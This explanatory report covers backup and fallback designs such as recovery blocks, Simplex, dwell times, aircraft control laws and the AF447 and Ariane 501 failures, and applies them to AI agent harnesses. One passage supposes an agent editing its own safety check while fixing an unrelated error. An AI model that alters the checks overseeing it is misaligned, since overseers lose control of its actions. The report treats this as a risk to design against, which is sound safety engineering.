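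The fallback and the checker don't have to be the same model. For the power-line job, the company could choose the most capable fallback that is likely to stay available when the primary is not, and have a model from another developer write the second list of power sources. That second model might be too weak to finish the isolation, but it would be useful as a checker if it missed different sources.

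A team that tests its primary model and possible fallbacks on the same jobs should record, for every job the primary fails, whether each fallback also fails and whether it makes the same mistake. If the primary fails 10% of the time, 1,000 jobs will produce about 100 failures. If a fallback also fails on about 60% of those, that is enough to estimate its rate to within about 10 percentage points. This precision could distinguish GPT-5 from Devstral, but not two closely matched models.

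## Backups that are deliberately simpler than the primary

A fallback model usually takes over the primary's whole job and does it less well, but control engineers often give the backup a smaller job, such as bringing a vehicle to a stop. They can test a simple backup thoroughly, and sometimes prove that it meets its specification. The hard part is making sure that the primary never leaves the backup in a situation it can't handle.

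### Recovery blocks

Brian Randell's group at Newcastle University developed one of the first general methods for switching to a simpler program. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, trace the recovery block to a paper of 1975. Simcox (1988), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, a review for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, gives the steps:

1. Save the current state of the data.
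2. Run the primary routine.
3. Apply an acceptance test to the result.
4. If the result passes, discard the saved state and carry on.
5. If it fails, restore the saved state, run an alternate routine and test that result too.
6. If no alternate passes, report a failure.

A routine that crashes or runs out of time also fails.

The alternates can be weaker than the primary. For tracking aircraft on radar, Simcox's suggested primary is a Kalman filter, which weighs each new reading against a prediction. The first alternate is a simpler filter, and the last is dead reckoning, which assumes that the aircraft has kept its speed and heading.

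*Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (Melliar-Smith, 1983) describes a block of code with several alternates for adding an item to a list. If the first two, which use different methods, both fail, the next leaves the list as it was and warns that the item is lost. The last alternate empties the list and warns that everything is lost. The rest of the program can continue from any of these results. A fallback model could likewise state which parts of the job it has left undone, so that the rest of the system can continue.

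#### The acceptance test

The test usually checks whether a result is acceptable, which is easier than checking whether it is correct. Melliar-Smith's test for a sorting routine checks that the output is in order and has the same sum as the input, so a faulty routine that turned the list 4, 1 into 2, 3 would pass.

A test also can't use information that the system doesn't have. Randell, Lee and Treleaven (1978) give the example of a stock-control program that can't detect a false delivery figure if the figure looks valid. In the power-line job, a test that reads "switch open" in the log can't establish that the switch is physically open.

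Simcox gives a formula for how much a poor test matters. Let *p* be the probability that a routine gives a wrong result, and *q* the probability that the test misjudges a result, whether right or wrong. If the primary and one alternate are equally reliable and all errors are independent, the formula is equivalent to:

*r* = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

P(failure) = *pq* + *r*(*pq* + *r*)

Here *r* is the probability that the test rejects a result. The table shows what happens if each routine is wrong 5% of the time:

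| Test misjudges | Wrong result accepted | Both results rejected | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 5% | 0.27% | 0.90% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 5.3% | 6.5% |

With the worst test, the block fails more often than the primary would alone. But most of those failures are detected, because the test has rejected both results, and the program can then stop. This makes the block better than the primary alone if the job has a safe state, and worse otherwise.

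Melliar-Smith analysed larger programs with nested recovery blocks and found that a better acceptance test reduced undetected errors, while adding a third or fourth alternate had almost no effect on them. The analysis assumed independence, which Melliar-Smith considered unrealistic for some faults. Recovery blocks don't protect against a design error that affects the primary, the alternates and the test.

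### The naval command-and-control experiment

In 1981, the Newcastle group began a project to try recovery blocks in a realistic system. *Software Fault Tolerance* (Anderson, Barrett and colleagues, 1985) reported a significant improvement in reliability. Simcox gives the details.

The system processed simulated radar, sonar and navigation data for a naval operator, who used its display to direct helicopter attacks on a hostile submarine. It had about 8,000 lines of code in 14 concurrent activities. Purpose-built hardware saved and restored the data quickly.

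The group carried out three phases of 60 runs. Whenever the system detected an error, an observer tried to find the fault behind it. The run continued until the scenario ended or a failure stopped it. The main measure was the share of potential failures from which the system recovered:

| Phase | Change from the previous phase | Potential failures averted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 68% |
| 2 | Corrected recovery software | 53% |
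| 3 | Improved recovery software, and some alternates by inexperienced programmers | 81% |

The average was about 67%, or 72% excluding the failures that the recovery mechanism itself caused. The mean time between failures rose from 0.31 hours to 0.74 hours. Both times are short partly because the group ran the simulation in a fast mode.

The benefit was real, but the acceptance tests and alternates added about 60% to the application software, and the system took 40% longer to run. The experiment can't show how much the quality of the alternates mattered, because the group changed the recovery software at the same time and could not repeat a run exactly. But the phase with inexperienced programmers had the best result, which shows that weak alternates can be useful.

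About a third of the potential failures still occurred, even though the helicopters and the submarine were simulated. Recovery would be harder with real helicopters, because restoring a computer's data doesn't return them to the ship.

### Actions that a computer can't undo

Restoring saved data works only if nothing outside the program has acted on the results. Randell (1975) called one form of this problem the domino effect. Suppose one agent plans the isolation of a power line and sends the plan to a second agent, which uses it to schedule the crews. If the first agent returns to a state from before it sent the plan, the second has to go back too, and so does any program that has used the schedule. In the worst case, every program returns to its starting point.

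Designers can prevent this among programs by making them save their states at matching points, but they can't do the same with people. If the harness in the power-line job restores its records to the moment before step 7, the log no longer shows the clearance that the crew leader already has, which is another way the clearance could go out twice.

The alternative is forward recovery, which corrects the situation without going back. In this case, the crew is sent the fixed message to treat the line as live and wait. Simcox warns that forward recovery depends heavily on the application and can be hard to design. A team therefore has to write and test the message in advance, along with a way to confirm that the crew has received it.

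It is better to apply the test before the action. The harness can hold the clearance message and send it only after checking that both switches are locked open. This catches a premature clearance, but it doesn't help if the primary becomes unavailable just after a correct one. To cover that case, the harness also has to check whether the backup could handle what comes next.

### The Simplex architecture

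The computer scientist Lui Sha described a design called Simplex in a 2001 paper. Simplex combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple one that engineers have verified, and a safety check that determines which of them is in control.

It is often impossible to tell whether a single command in a control system is correct, because many different steering angles, for example, may be reasonable at a given moment. Sha (2008) explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that the system can safely carry out such a command if the simple controller could still keep the resulting state stable. The safety check rejects any command that might lead to a state the simple controller could not stabilize.

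The complex controller therefore doesn't have to be trustworthy, or even understandable. Sha's example is a pump that gives a patient more painkiller when they press a button. The pump as a whole has to be safe even though nobody can verify the patient's behavior.

Sha's sorting example works in a similar way. A fast, unverified program may rearrange the items in a list but can't change, add or delete any. A verified routine checks that the output is in order, and a timer limits how long the fast program can take. If the fast program is late or its output is out of order, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. This closes the gap in Melliar-Smith's test, because the fast program can't turn 4, 1 into 2, 3. The system sorts correctly no matter what replaces the fast program, even a person, so a language model could replace it too.

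#### What counts as a simple backup

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarises Sha's argument that reliability depends less on how different the components are than on having a simple, reliable core. By "simple", Sha means that few states are left to check. A program that engineers have formally verified and can use unchanged has none left. Even a small, weak language model isn't simple in this sense, because no team can test it on every possible input.

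An old program can also qualify as a simple backup if engineers know it well enough. Sha counts the backup control laws of the Boeing 777 as simple because they came from an aircraft with decades of service. Melliar-Smith reports that NASA staff similarly suggested keeping an early, highly validated version of a flight-control program as the alternate whenever engineers introduce an improved one. Simplex was partly a tool for upgrades. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes it as a way to change control software safely while the system is running.

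A company that replaces one model with another could likewise keep the old one as its fallback. Months of records from the company's own jobs would be useful evidence, but much weaker than a proof.

#### Protecting the backup from the primary

Sha requires proof that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller or the software that switches to it. The simple controller also has to run in time and work despite every fault the designers have assumed possible.

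An agent that can edit files on the computer running its harness could easily break the first of these conditions by changing the safety check, perhaps while trying to fix an unrelated error. The check and the backup should run where the agent's tools can't reach them, and shouldn't depend on the agent's network connection or model provider.

### Why a weaker backup has to take over earlier

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its backup needs half a second to take over before it brakes. The stopping distance is:

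*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the delay and *a* the deceleration. A backup that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 10 + 50 = 60 m to stop, while one that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 10 + 100 = 110 m. If the primary starts to malfunction, the weaker backup has to take over while the obstacle is still 110 m away, 2.5 seconds earlier than the stronger one.

A backup's recoverable states are the states from which it can reach safety. In this example, a state is recoverable if the gap to the obstacle is at least *d*. A weaker backup has fewer recoverable states.

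A safety check can control when the switch happens, but an outage or a legal order can force one at any moment. If the primary is cut off 80 m from the obstacle, the stronger backup stops with 20 m to spare, but the weaker one hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s, even if the primary would have braked in time.

The primary therefore has to stay within states the backup can recover from, even when nothing is wrong, so a company that chooses a cheaper, weaker backup may have to run its primary more cautiously every day. For example, if the vehicle can see only 60 m of clear road, it can travel at 20 m/s with the stronger backup but at no more than 14.5 m/s with the weaker one.

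For a model that runs on a provider's servers, the delay may matter more than the strength of the backup. If the harness waits ten seconds before it treats a request as failed, the vehicle travels 200 m before either backup starts to brake, and the total stopping distances become 250 m and 300 m. Cutting the delay to half a second saves 190 m, while the better brakes save only 50 m. The harness could do this by letting the backup act whenever a fresh command fails to arrive on time, without first diagnosing the cause.

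### Recoverable states in the power-line job

Suppose the electricity company's backup is an ordinary program that can send fixed messages to the crew and call an engineer. It can't operate switches or interpret replies.

Up to step 6, a cut-off doesn't endanger the crew, because they don't yet have a clearance. From step 7, the backup has to be able to reach them. The harness should therefore test the backup's radio link and confirm that the crew leader knows what the fixed message means before the primary sends the clearance. If the link is down, the state after step 7 isn't recoverable and the primary shouldn't send the clearance, even if every switch is in the right position.

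The hospital on the line adds a time limit. Its generator has enough fuel to run for four hours after the line loses power. Suppose an engineer needs an hour and a half to reach the control room and another hour to restore the line. Someone has to call the engineer within an hour and a half of the power going off (4 − 1.5 − 1 = 1.5). If the job isn't finished by then, the harness should call the engineer even if the primary is working normally.

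If the fallback model could direct the restoration itself in an hour, the primary could continue alone for up to three hours. A weaker fallback would have to start earlier, as with the brakes.

The limits also change as the job progresses. If the crew cuts out a damaged length of cable, restoring the line might take three hours instead of one. If the engineer is still an hour and a half away, the total is four and a half hours, which is longer than the generator can cover. The crew shouldn't cut the cable until the engineer is in the control room, and then only within the first hour.

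The harness can apply these rules without judging whether the primary's plan is good. It needs only the state of the switches and the radio link, the time, and the longest each kind of recovery could take. The recovery times are the least reliable of these, because an estimate of one hour is useless if the road to the control room is flooded.

### When switching back and forth makes things worse

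A cut-off may end after a few minutes and then happen again. Alternating between the primary and backup controllers can be unstable even if each works well alone. This is a standard result in the theory of switched systems, which studies systems that change from one set of rules to another.

Suppose two controllers take turns running a boiler to bring the errors in temperature and pressure to zero. At each step, controller A removes both existing errors, but correcting the pressure creates a new temperature error twice as large as the old pressure error. Controller B also removes both, but correcting the temperature creates a new pressure error twice as large as the old temperature error.

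If A runs alone from a pressure error of 1, the first step leaves a temperature error of 2 and the second leaves no error at all. B also removes any error within two steps. But if they alternate, the error doubles each time:

| Step | Controller | Temperature error | Pressure error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | A | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | A | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 16 |

After ten steps, the error is 1,024. Each controller leaves the kind of error that the other handles worst, and neither runs long enough to remove the error it leaves.

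#### Minimum waiting times

The remedy is to make each controller run for a minimum time, which engineers call the dwell time. In the boiler example, two steps are enough. More generally, suppose that after a controller has run for time *t*, the error is at most *C*e^(−λ*t*) times what it was at the start. *C* allows for a temporary increase, and λ is the rate at which the error then shrinks. If both controllers run for at least τ, the error shrinks at every turn as long as:

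τ > ln(*C*) / λ

If the error can temporarily grow fourfold and then shrinks at a rate of 0.1 per minute, each controller has to run for about 14 minutes.

This formula assumes that the system can choose when to make both switches. After a cut-off, it can choose only when to return to the primary. The primary might then fail again immediately, leaving the error up to *C* times larger, so the backup has to run long enough to make up for that as well. This raises the minimum time on the backup to 2 ln(*C*) / λ, or about 28 minutes. The system should therefore switch to the backup at once but be slow to return.

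Language models have no known *C* or λ, so nobody can calculate a safe waiting time for them this way. Frequent switching may also do no harm, as in the coding trials where an agent changed models at random at every step. It is more likely to cause trouble when the two models organise the work differently. If the primary files documents by date and the fallback files them by customer, either model alone would eventually produce a usable archive, but switching every few minutes could leave most documents partway between the two filing systems.

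For an agent, a rule based on progress is probably better than one based on elapsed time. The harness could wait to return to the primary until the fallback has finished a step and recorded the result. In the power-line job, it might wait until the earthing is complete, whether that takes ten minutes or an hour.

#### Smooth transfer

A single switch can also cause a jolt if the backup starts with an empty memory. For example, a cruise control might set the throttle by adding two numbers. The first is 5 percentage points for every 1 m/s the vehicle is below its set speed. The second is a correction that builds up over time, such as on a long hill.

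Suppose the primary is holding the throttle at 40% on a hill, with the vehicle 1 m/s too slow. A backup that starts with no correction will set the throttle to 5%, and the vehicle will slow sharply. If it starts with a correction of 35 percentage points, it will set the throttle to 40%, and the driver won't notice the switch. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. It is possible only if the system has stored the primary's last command and the backup can calculate its starting correction from it.

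For an agent, the equivalent is to keep the decisions already in force, as in the earlier example of the two load forecasts.

But a smooth transfer also carries over the primary's mistakes. If the safety check has just rejected a command for full throttle, the backup shouldn't begin at full throttle. What the harness passes on should therefore depend on why it is switching. After an outage, it can normally pass on the last command it accepted. After a rejected command, it should give the backup the vehicle's measured state and let it choose its first action, even if the passengers feel a jolt.

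### Can the method work for open-ended tasks?

Runtime assurance is the general name for checking a system as it runs and switching to a safer controller when necessary. The main objection to using it for language-model agents is that nobody can compute the recoverable states of an open-ended task.

The vehicle's state consists of a speed and a distance, and physics determines how they change. The state of an agent negotiating with a supplier includes what the supplier now believes and what each side has promised, and no equation predicts how an email will change these. It is also unclear what a simple backup would do, since even sending nothing for two days could end the negotiation.

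Melliar-Smith anticipated part of this difficulty in a 1983 report. The report defined a system as something that provides a specified service, in order to exclude "intelligent" systems that determine their own goals and methods. People did not yet understand such systems well enough to consider their reliability.

Mathematics also limits how well a safety check can screen programs that an agent writes and runs itself. No procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever delete a particular file. A safety check can get around this by rejecting every program it can't prove harmless, but it will then reject many harmless ones.

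A system needs to know only some of its recoverable states, as long as that set is easy to check and large enough to work in. For example, an agent that reorganises a company's files could work on a copy, leaving the originals untouched until a person approves the result. Every state in which the originals are intact is then recoverable, however badly the agent or its fallback behaves, and the backup only has to discard the copy. The agent can still do open-ended work, because the check depends only on where it writes.

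This approach covers any action that the harness can confine or delay. For the remaining actions, such as payments and messages, a team can write separate rules. These rules have to limit the combined effect of actions as well as each action individually. A limit of $100 per payment gives little protection if the agent can make a thousand payments, so the harness also has to limit the total.

A team could instead use another language model to judge whether the backup could recover from each proposed action. That would cover more kinds of work, but the safety check would no longer be simple or verified. As the table for recovery blocks shows, a check that is wrong 20% of the time can cause more failures than it prevents. Such a model is more useful as an extra check that can stop an action but can't approve one that the fixed rules forbid.

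The objection therefore holds for only part of an agent's work. In the power-line job, a team can write rules for the switches, the radio link and the generator's fuel, but not for a long conversation in which the crew leader gradually comes to believe that the line is already earthed. Every message might pass the harness's checks, and a simple backup couldn't detect the misunderstanding. The crew's own voltage test, which is outside the agent, protects against that.

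## How aircraft pass control to simpler systems

Manufacturers build airliners to keep flying with fewer functions when a computer fails. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. If the computers lose information they need, they switch to a simpler set of rules.

### Airbus control laws

Airbus calls these sets of rules control laws. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French accident investigators' account of the loss of Air France flight 447, describes the laws of the Airbus A330:

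| Law | Stick forward or back | Stick left or right | Protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Sets how hard the aircraft pulls up or pushes down | Sets how fast it rolls | Limits on pitch, bank, structural load, speed and angle of attack |
| Alternate 1 | Same as normal | Same as normal | Fewer, with nothing to prevent a stall |
| Alternate 2 | Same as normal | Moves the surfaces directly | Fewer, with nothing to prevent a stall |
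| Direct | Moves the surfaces directly | Moves the surfaces directly | None |

The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. Above a critical angle, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. In normal law, the computers keep the aircraft below that angle even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. In alternate and direct law, they only warn of a stall, with a voice repeating "stall", a cricket sound and a light.

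The A330 measures its airspeed with three Pitot probes, tubes that face into the airflow. Its main flight computers use the middle of the three values, so one bad reading does little harm. If the readings are 275, 274 and 273 knots and one drops to 60, the middle value barely changes. But if ice blocks two probes at once and both readings drop, the middle value is one of the bad readings.

The computers therefore also check how fast the middle of the three airspeed readings falls. A drop of more than 30 knots in one second would take a deceleration of about 1.5 g, so the computers treat it as a fault and change to alternate 2 law. They do the same if they have already rejected one reading and the other two disagree too much.

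Mechanical faults can also end normal law. Airbus' *A320 family Digest of available enhancements* (2026) describes how leaking water can freeze around the cables that move an A320's tailplane, jamming the tailplane and putting the aircraft in alternate law. An A320 in alternate law may change to direct law when the crew lowers the landing gear. The crew is busy at that point but knows when to expect the change.

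When the control law changes, a chime sounds and a message on the central screen shows the crew which law is in force and that they have lost protections. The symbols on each pilot's main display also change. According to Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2023), the pilot then has to keep the aircraft's limits in mind. A change of law therefore gives the pilot extra work just after something else has gone wrong.

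### Different computers for the same controls

The A330 has three primary flight control computers and two secondary ones. Airbus used different processors and separately written software for the two types, an approach called design diversity, so that one design fault would be less likely to disable all five. The secondary computers are less capable and can fly the aircraft only in direct law.

Each computer also has two channels. One calculates the commands and the other checks them, and if they disagree for too long, the computer shuts itself down and another takes over. This protects against a computer that sends wrong commands, but a false alarm can shut down a healthy computer.

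The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three different types of processor. Boeing's supplier used a different compiler for each type, but all the processors run the same program. The variety protects against a fault in a chip or a compiler, but a mistake in the program itself could affect every processor. Boeing therefore added a direct mode that bypasses the primary computers and sends the pilots' commands to simpler electronics near the control surfaces.

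Both manufacturers made the last backup both simple and different from the primary system. Littlewood and Miller's theory of coincident failures gives a reason for the difference, and Sha's Simplex design gives a reason for the simplicity.

### The Space Shuttle's backup software

The Space Shuttle carried five identical computers. During launch and landing, four of them ran the primary flight software, written by IBM. The fifth ran a backup program written separately by Rockwell, in case a fault in the primary software stopped the other four at once.

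The backup software was smaller than the primary because it left out most of what the primary did in orbit. It could still get the crew to orbit or bring them home. While the primary was in control, the backup tracked the flight by reading the sensor data that the primary requested.

The astronauts had to engage the backup themselves by pressing a button on the hand controller. An automatic switch would have been faster, but a fault in it could have taken control away from four healthy computers. The crew could not simply switch back during a launch or landing. No crew had to use the backup in flight.

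The connection between the Shuttle's primary and backup programs caused the programme's best-known software fault. On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the first scheduled launch, the backup could not synchronise with the primary. At startup, the primary computers had scheduled some tasks one cycle early relative to the others, so the backup treated the mistimed data as unreliable and ignored it. NASA called off the launch, restarted the computers and launched two days later.

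According to John Garman, a NASA software manager, the fault had about a 1 in 67 chance of appearing at each start-up. A team that restarted the system 50 times would have had a 47% chance of never seeing it ((66/67)⁵⁰). The primary could fly the Shuttle with the fault present, so tests of the primary alone would probably have missed it.

One successful switch to a fallback model therefore proves little, so a team that simulates cut-offs should repeat them many times.

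### How regulators certify degraded modes

Regulators treat a degraded mode as part of the aircraft, so the manufacturer has to show that pilots can fly in it. Section 25.672 of the US standards for large airliners requires the aircraft to remain safely controllable after a failure of its powered or automatic flight controls, even if the failure happens at the worst speed or altitude for it. Pilots must also get a clear warning of any such failure that could put them in danger if they didn't know about it.

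Section 25.1309 limits how often a failure may happen based on its severity. A failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be extremely improbable, which regulators take to mean about one in a billion per flight hour, and no single fault may cause it. A failure that only adds to the crew's work may be much more common.

Test pilots then judge how the aircraft handles. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has a method that grades handling as satisfactory, adequate or controllable. The required grade depends on the probability of the failure, the weather and how close the aircraft is to its limits. A mode that pilots may meet in ordinary weather has to handle better than one that follows several rare failures. The pilots test dangerous combinations of these factors in a simulator.

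A company could grade a fallback model the same way. A fallback it expects to need every week should be able to do nearly all of the work, but one it expects to need every few years may only have to keep people safe.

These rules also depend on assumptions about how people will react. An engineer can show that an aircraft is controllable in alternate law, but it is much harder to test whether a surprised crew will control it.

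### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes. The captain had left the cockpit for a rest eight minutes earlier, and the two copilots were at the controls. BEA reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders:

| Time (UTC) | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnect. The law changes from normal to alternate. The stall warning sounds briefly twice. | The copilot on the right takes control and pulls the nose up. |
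| 2:10:16 | The nose is rising towards 11 degrees. | The copilot on the left says that they have lost the speeds, and mentions alternate law. |
| 2:10:36 | The left speed display recovers and shows 223 knots. The aircraft has lost about 50 knots. | The left copilot has asked the right one several times to descend. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and keeps sounding. | The right copilot applies full thrust and pulls the nose up. |
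| About 2:11:06 | All three speeds agree, at 185 knots. The aircraft is nearing its highest point, about 38,000 feet. | The right copilot keeps pulling. |
| 2:11:37 | The aircraft is stalled and falling. | The left copilot takes control. The right one takes it back almost at once without saying so. |
| About 2:11:45 | The speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. | The captain has just returned. |
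| About 2:12:17 | The speeds recover and the stall warning starts again. | The right copilot pushes the nose down. |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board. | |

The left speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The speeds agreed again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected, but the aircraft stayed in alternate law until the end of the flight.

At 2:10:05, the autopilot passed control to a pilot, and the computers switched from normal law to alternate law, which has fewer protections. The copilot could have held the stick fully back in normal law without stalling the aircraft, but the same action could stall it in alternate law. Before the failure, the computers had met the requirement to stay below the critical angle without any help from the crew. Now the pilots had to meet it, much as a fallback model can inherit a specification gap.

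Moving the stick left or right now also drove the control surfaces directly, and the copilot made large, fast corrections, almost from one stop to the other. Moving it forward or back felt much as before, so the copilot could not tell from its feel that the stall protection was gone.

#### Training

Investigators, journalists and courts have given different weight to the crew, the displays and the aircraft's design. Flying's *The Final Chapter* describes BEA's findings as nearly all about the crew's training and expectations. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* stresses that the pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

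All three pilots had practised handling unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous training season. BEA lists only one stall exercise for the copilot on the left. He did it in alternate law during a course he finished in 1998, more than ten years before the accident.

High altitude also leaves little room for error. At the speed Air France 447 was flying, the stall warning sounds only about 1.5 degrees above the usual angle of attack. Pilots generally fear flying too fast as well, although BEA considers that danger much smaller in modern aircraft. A pilot who thinks the aircraft is going too fast may raise the nose, which is the wrong response to a stall.

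#### Displays and design

The stall warning gave misleading feedback late in the fall. To prevent false alarms, the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid when all the measured speeds were below 60 knots, so the warning stopped when the stall was deepest. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back. The crew could easily have thought that lowering the nose was causing the problem.

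This may help explain why the crew never recovered from the stall, but it can't explain how the stall began, because the warning had already sounded for 54 seconds without a correct response. The A330 also did not show the pilots their angle of attack, the one measurement that would have confirmed the stall.

Another display, the flight director, may have contributed to the climb. Its crossbars show a pilot where to steer. They disappear when the speed readings disagree and return automatically when two readings agree again, in a mode that holds a vertical speed. The crew had not switched the bars off, so if they returned while the aircraft was climbing, they could have guided the pilot to keep climbing.

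#### The courts

In 2023, a court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. It found that the companies had made some careless errors but saw no certain causal link with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). An appeals court reversed the acquittal on 21 May 2026 and fined each company €225,000, the maximum. Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* quotes its ruling that they were "solely and entirely responsible". Both companies deny the charges, and the legal battle was expected to continue, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

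BEA investigates accidents to prevent more of them and does not assign blame, so it could list the pilots' actions as causes without holding them responsible. The appeals court had to decide who was legally at fault. A company can be responsible for a pilot's wrong action if it failed to prepare the pilot for a situation it knew about. The probes were a known problem. AVweb reports that Airbus and Air France had already begun to replace them, but that the European regulator had not made the change mandatory.

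Crews of other A330s and A340s had previously lost their airspeed readings in cruise and landed safely. The handover was therefore survivable, but its outcome depended heavily on the crew.

### How Airbus improved its degraded modes

Airbus has since strengthened the three barriers that failed on Air France 447: the autopilot, the crew's awareness and the computers' protections. Its *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes the upgrades for existing aircraft.

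The biggest change is that the autopilot can stay on when speed readings fail, instead of handing control to the pilots. Older autopilots needed two independent speed sources that agreed. An upgraded aircraft can estimate its speed to within 15 knots from its angle of attack, its weight and the load on its wings, and the autopilot can keep working on that estimate alone. If the estimate fails too, the autopilot can still hold the aircraft level on a steady heading, as long as the flaps and slats are retracted. Even this limited function would have been enough to get Air France 447 through the first minute.

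If the pilots do have to take over, they get more help than before:

- A red "STALL" message appears on the main display along with the sound.
- The aircraft warns of a bank of more than 45 degrees in alternate and direct law. Older versions gave no such warning in the laws where the pilots most needed it.
- In alternate law, the computers limit how far the pilot can raise the nose, as long as the flaps and slats are retracted. This delays a stall but doesn't rule it out.

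According to Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024), the stall warning on upgraded A320s stays active at low speeds, which removes the misleading feedback.

Some earlier A320s had a backup speed scale, but to use it the crew had to switch off all three air data units, which also ended automatic control of the cabin pressure. They could not go back to the normal speeds if those recovered. The newer display can be turned on and off, so a crew can try the backup without giving up the normal speeds.

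In an agent system, the harness's fixed warning to the power-line crew serves a similar purpose by giving the fallback model time to read the record before it acts.

### China Airlines 202

On 14 June 2020, all three primary flight control computers on a China Airlines A330 shut down as it landed on a wet runway at Taipei Songshan airport. Aviation Safety Network reports that the spoilers, automatic brakes and both thrust reversers then failed. Spoilers are wing panels that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway, and reversers direct engine thrust forwards. The crew braked manually as hard as they could and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. None of the 87 people on board was hurt.

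World of Aviation reports that the runway was 2,600 metres long and that 10 metres were left when the aircraft stopped. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so if the crew braked over 1,500 metres from 135 knots, landing half a knot faster would have used up those 10 metres.

The computers' own checks had shut them down. In each computer, the command and monitoring channels have to be closely in step. *A real-world Byzantine failure* (Daniels, 2021) summarises the finding of Taiwan's investigators that the channels were slightly out of step. At touchdown, the computers switch from flight rules to ground rules for steering, and they did so while the pilot was using the pedals. The two channels therefore calculated different rudder commands, and each computer treated the difference as a fault.

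The three computers ran the same software under the same conditions, so the second and third failed for the same reason as the first. This common-cause failure came from the safety check, which acted like an acceptance test that rejects a correct result. The secondary computers ran different software and kept working.

But the secondary computers were adequate only for flying and steering the aircraft. The ground spoilers, automatic brakes and reversers all depended on the primary computers, which failed just when the aircraft needed to stop. The same failure would have been far less dangerous on a dry or longer runway. According to FlightGlobal, Taiwan's regulator told A330 operators to consider how a wet runway affects braking.

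An agent can have the same kind of hidden dependence. Suppose the company in the power-line job uses its primary model's provider to turn the crew's radio messages into text. If that provider fails, the fallback model may be able to direct the crew but unable to receive their messages. The simplest way to find such a dependence is to turn off the primary provider during a practice job and see what else stops.

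### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket had two identical inertial reference systems, a primary and a backup, to measure its movement and orientation. Both failed almost together on its flight of 4 June 1996. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, according to the European Space Agency's summary *Ariane 501* (1996).

The fault was in code from Ariane 4. It converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed to a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large. The software treated the error as a hardware fault and shut down the unit, as its specification required.

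The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that the backup unit failed first and the active unit failed about one data cycle later, a fraction of a second, so there was no working unit to switch to. The active unit then sent a diagnostic message, which the rocket's main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct an error that did not exist, and the rocket veered and broke up.

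Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense for a broken part, but not for a design fault that both units share.

According to BTW Media, Ariane 5 also did not need the calculation after lift-off, and the engineers had kept it for consistency with Ariane 4. The specification for the units left out Ariane 5's flight path, and the full tests used simulated outputs instead of the real units. A test with a real unit and realistic data could have exposed the fault on the ground.

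ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* recommends switching off the function at lift-off and not letting any sensor stop sending its best available data. A rough measurement would have been more useful to the rocket than none.

A second copy of an agent's harness has the same weakness. If a strange character in a tool result crashes the first copy, the second will crash when it reads the same result. A spare copy helps when a server breaks down, but getting past a faulty tool result requires different software or a way to skip the result and flag it.

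### The A320 recall of November 2025

In late 2025, Airbus had to return thousands of aircraft to earlier software. On 30 October, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, according to NTSB Reports (2025), a site that republishes US accident records, but 22 people suffered minor injuries.

BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* describes 4 to 5 seconds of uncontrolled movement before the autopilot corrected it. The movement likely happened while one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) was taking over from another. If so, the failover worked, but people were hurt in the few seconds it took.

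Airbus traced the problem to version L104 of the ELAC software on one type of hardware, and blamed exposure to solar flares. *Single event upset*, from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, reports that no burst of solar protons was under way that day, and that most experts think a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is more likely to have changed data in the computer's memory. The US investigation was still open when NTSB Reports published its account, which lists the software's design only as a possible factor.

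#### Going back one version

On 28 November, Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) told operators to return to the previous software version, L103+, before the next flight. In the worst case, the fault could have moved the tail surfaces hard enough to overstress the aircraft. Airbus estimated that the change would take three hours of labour per aircraft. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft might need it.

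The work went quickly because the earlier software version was already approved and had been used in service. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) reports that most aircraft could have the software installed between flights, while some older ones needed new hardware. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that fewer than 100 aircraft soon remained to be changed.

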